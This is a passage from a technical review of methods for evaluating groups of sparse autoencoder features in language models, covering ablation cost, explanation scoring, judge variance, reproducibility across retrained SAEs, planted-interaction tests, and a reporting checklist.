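Some of this computation is easy to avoid because an intervention doesn't change the activations of earlier layers. The experimenter can store those activations and run only the later layers. For an SAE three quarters of the way through the model, this skips about three quarters of the computation.

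Screening saves more runs. Suppose the experimenter first measures 64 subsets for each of the 10,000 combinations of group and prompt, which is enough for a rough fit of the 17 first-order coefficients. The experimenter then measures the remaining 320 subsets only for the tenth of combinations with the largest residuals. The total is 640,000 + 320,000 = 960,000 runs, a quarter of the original. However, a residual based on 64 subsets is noisy, so the screen will drop some groups with real interactions.

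With a fixed budget, more prompts mean fewer subsets per prompt. The original 3.84 million runs would also cover 1,000 prompts per group with 38 subsets each, but 38 measurements can't determine the 137 coefficients of a pairwise fit. Fitting one set of coefficients to all the prompts would need fewer measurements, but it can make features appear to interact. If a feature raises the readout by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the pooled fit gives it an effect of 0 and explains none of the variation it causes, even if its effect adds perfectly to the others on every prompt.

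Searching for interacting pairs by ablating all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take 31 days per prompt at the same speed. But ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so only pairs of active features need testing. If 60 features are active, they form 1,770 pairs, which take 35 seconds to test. The search then covers only pairs that are active together on the chosen prompts.

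### Writing and scoring explanations

Explanations of a group usually start from explanations of its members, which are often poor. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The explanations came from Delphi, a widely used library by the research group EleutherAI that scores them by detection and fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered 19 of the 50 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The other seven described the texts on which a feature fires, when its effect on the next token would have explained it better. This last mistake is especially serious for groups, because interaction concerns the features' effects on the output.

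Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that could write test sentences, steer Gemma and revise its explanations. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so explaining every member of 100 separate groups of 16 would cost roughly $600 to $2,700. They also asked human interpretability researchers to write explanations using prompt tests and steering. The scores are averages over 27 features, and the overall score includes a third test based on text embeddings:

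| Written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The experts' explanations may have scored lowest for reasons other than a poor understanding of the features. One expert explained that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. The experts tried to cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the judge had trouble applying all the qualifications. Another possible reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated explanations and judged all the explanations.

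The agent also learned little from seeing its score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2 per cent improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, since knowing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation did better than both the agent and Delphi.

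For a group, predicting the results of interventions would be a better task for the judge than detection. In the OR gate example, the readout is 4. Given the explanation "either feature is enough", the judge should predict that removing one feature leaves the readout at 4 and removing both drops it to 0. Given "both features are necessary", it should predict 0 whether one or both are removed. Detection can't distinguish between these explanations, because both fit the same texts. Whoever writes the explanations should not see the interventions used for the final score.

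### How much the judge's score varies

Even with a suitable task, the score depends on details of the pipeline. Many studies use these scores to compare SAE architectures. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did for all four kinds of score they tested, in both Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

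In Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, and architecture for less than 7 per cent. In Apertus, architecture's share was largest for detection scores, at 11 per cent, but the collection of texts accounted for 50 per cent of the variance in those scores. Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a feature can be specific to computer code, for example. But even between two collections of general web text, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped less than chance would predict.

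Unstable scores are a particular problem when they determine which features belong to a group. Two groups of the ten best features out of 250 would share only 0.4 features on average, given the chance-level overlap between draws mentioned earlier.

Averaging each feature's score over several draws helps. With *k* independent draws, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features rises from *r* to

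*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With one draw, detection has a share of only 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus. Reaching 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues class as good, would take about 14 draws in Pythia and 40 in Apertus. They suggest a minimum check that needs fewer draws: repeat the evaluation on a few draws and be wary of the scores if *r* is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Comparing the explanations is not a substitute, because they remained similar in wording and meaning even when the scores changed a lot.

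### Combining the results

A single number for a whole evaluation can hide the groups that matter most. If 95 groups have a first-order residual of 0.02 and five have a residual of 0.5, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.044. Neither shows that separate scores fail badly for five groups. Reporting the full distribution shows this and takes no extra work.

A pipeline can also easily overstate how certain a combined result is, because groups share features, prompts share templates and tasks differ from one another. In Guo and colleagues' comparison between attribution and FDFI, the 95 per cent interval for attribution's advantage ran from 0.36 to 0.60 when they resampled prompts within each task, and from −0.18 to 1.44 when they also resampled the tasks. The second interval includes zero, so the comparison supports an advantage for attribution on these tasks but not on tasks in general.

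Combining several scores into one is also risky because, when the scores disagree, their average would mostly reflect which ones someone chose to include. Chanin trained four versions of an SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including some scores based on ablating groups, a different version scored best with each seed. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was a moderate 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 when they were similar.

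### Retraining the SAE

A group of features found in one SAE may not exist in another trained on the same data. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of features recur when the random seed changes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablating a feature in one SAE has the same effect as ablating its closest match in another. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are image encoders (networks that turn images into vectors), so the figures may differ for language models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each and matched them one to one with features in the other four by the similarity of their directions. Li then compared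 how ablating the original feature and ablating its match changed the encoder's output, and counted the ablation as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original feature's change.

| Setting | Matched pairs that carried over | Features that carried over to all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
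| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pairs carried over when Li shuffled the matches or matched features with those of an SAE whose directions stayed random. The matches are therefore informative, but a close match doesn't guarantee that a pair will carry over. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions in both the encoder and the decoder did not.

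Few of the failures occur because one SAE splits a feature that the other keeps whole. Li tested this by replacing the single match with up to eight features from the second SAE, chosen to reproduce the first feature's contribution. The number of successes hardly changed, at 304, 1,058 and 1,795. Even a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features raised the counts only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852.

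These tests all examined one original feature at a time, so we don't know what happens to a group. If each of 16 members had an independent 70 per cent chance of carrying over, all 16 would do so only 0.3 per cent of the time. But stable features may well occur together, and a group's total effect could survive even if its members changed. Li cites work in which the subspaces that features span were reproducible when single features were not.

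An experimenter should therefore repeat the whole selection procedure in a retrained SAE, instead of looking for a match for each member, and then compare the joint effects of the two groups. Comparing the total vectors that the two groups add at the SAE's own layer may be a way to screen for agreement with little compute. Li made this comparison for pairs of single features over many images. With the same limit on the difference, it predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A few groups would still need a check at the output, because one of Li's pairs consistently agreed at the layer and disagreed at the output.

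Two groups of features can add the same total vector but divide it differently among their members, as Ma and colleagues' rotated features do, and their interaction scores will then differ. The finding that certain features jointly control the answer could therefore hold after retraining even if the finding that they interact does not.

### Testing the pipeline on planted interactions

Nobody has a list of the true groups in a language model, so researchers can't directly check whether a pipeline finds them. Artificial data can help because the experimenter knows the answer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from more than 16,000 known features. Some are nested or correlated, and a few fire often while many fire rarely.

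Chanin's tests on artificial activations, described earlier, used a version with 16,384 features. Some tasks required recognising a logical combination, such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both active". On these tasks, the accuracy of a probe that could use 16 of an SAE's features was a good guide to how well the SAE had recovered the true directions, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The SAEs had room for only 4,096 features, so the rarer true features served as a negative control, since a measure shouldn't give an SAE credit for features it had no room to learn. Targeted probe perturbation failed this control. With groups of ten, its correlation with SAE quality was 0.42 for the features that didn't fit and close to zero for those that did.

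These tasks test whether several features together identify a combination, but not whether a pipeline finds interactions, because the artificial data has no later layers for the features to interact in. To test that, the experimenter has to add a readout with planted interactions. For example, the readout could equal 4 whenever A or B is active, plus 2 for each of C and D that is active. The correct pairwise difference is then −4 for A and B and 0 for every other pair.

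The pipeline should first run on the true features. If it misses the OR gate there, the problem is in the sampling or the fit. If it finds the gate among the true features but not among those of a trained SAE, the problem is in the dictionary. For instance, the SAE may have split A into two features that fire in different contexts, so B appears to interact with one on some prompts and with the other on the rest. Some readouts should contain no interactions, to measure how often the pipeline reports one that isn't there. Others should contain XOR gates and backups, which many methods miss.

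Finding planted interactions shows only that a pipeline can find interactions of that kind. Results can also change with the details of the artificial data. Chanin found that the correlation between spurious correlation removal and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the same synthetic model.

A different check uses held-out data from the real model. Ma and colleagues test whether their fits can predict the effects of untried subsets of the same group on the same prompt. Guo and colleagues test their groups on new prompts to see whether the choice of features generalises. A claim that a group holds across prompts needs both tests, preferably with prompts from different templates than those used to choose the group.

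### Does a good explanation make a group useful?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features with good explanations also steer a model well. It covers 90 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score is the usual automated one. For the steering score, a language model rates whether the steered text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

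Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (tau of 0.54) and absent or slightly negative in the two densest sets (−0.22 and −0.05).

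Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This improved steering by 52.5 per cent on average over the best earlier selection method. Among SAEs with these selected features, the relationship with interpretability disappeared or became negative. The second analysis used each SAE's improvement from selection, so it isn't a direct repeat of the first. But both suggest that interpretability is a weak guide to usefulness, even for single features. The study didn't test groups, where interactions between steering directions are another reason to expect a gap between interpretability and usefulness. An evaluation meant to support steering therefore has to measure steering directly.

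### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for automated scores, which covers the collection of texts, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. A group-level evaluation also needs to report enough detail for readers to reconstruct the groups and the interventions.

| Part of the evaluation | Minimum to state |
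|---|---|
| Group | The SAE and layer, the size of the group, and the rule for choosing its members |
| Prompts | Their source and number, how many members are active on them, and which ones served for selection and which for testing |
| Intervention | The readout, the tokens affected, the replacement value, and what happens to the SAE's error |
| Subsets | How many, the probability of keeping each feature, and the split between fitting and testing |
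| Effects | The joint effect, the sum of the separate effects, and the residual, each with its spread over groups and prompts |
| Controls | The same figures for matched random groups, and results on planted interactions, including false alarms |
| Explanation | The claim it makes about the group, and who or what wrote it |
| Judge | The model and its task, the texts, the number of draws, and a measure of stability |
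| Retraining | Whether the same procedure finds a group with a similar joint effect in an SAE trained from another seed, or a statement that nobody has checked |
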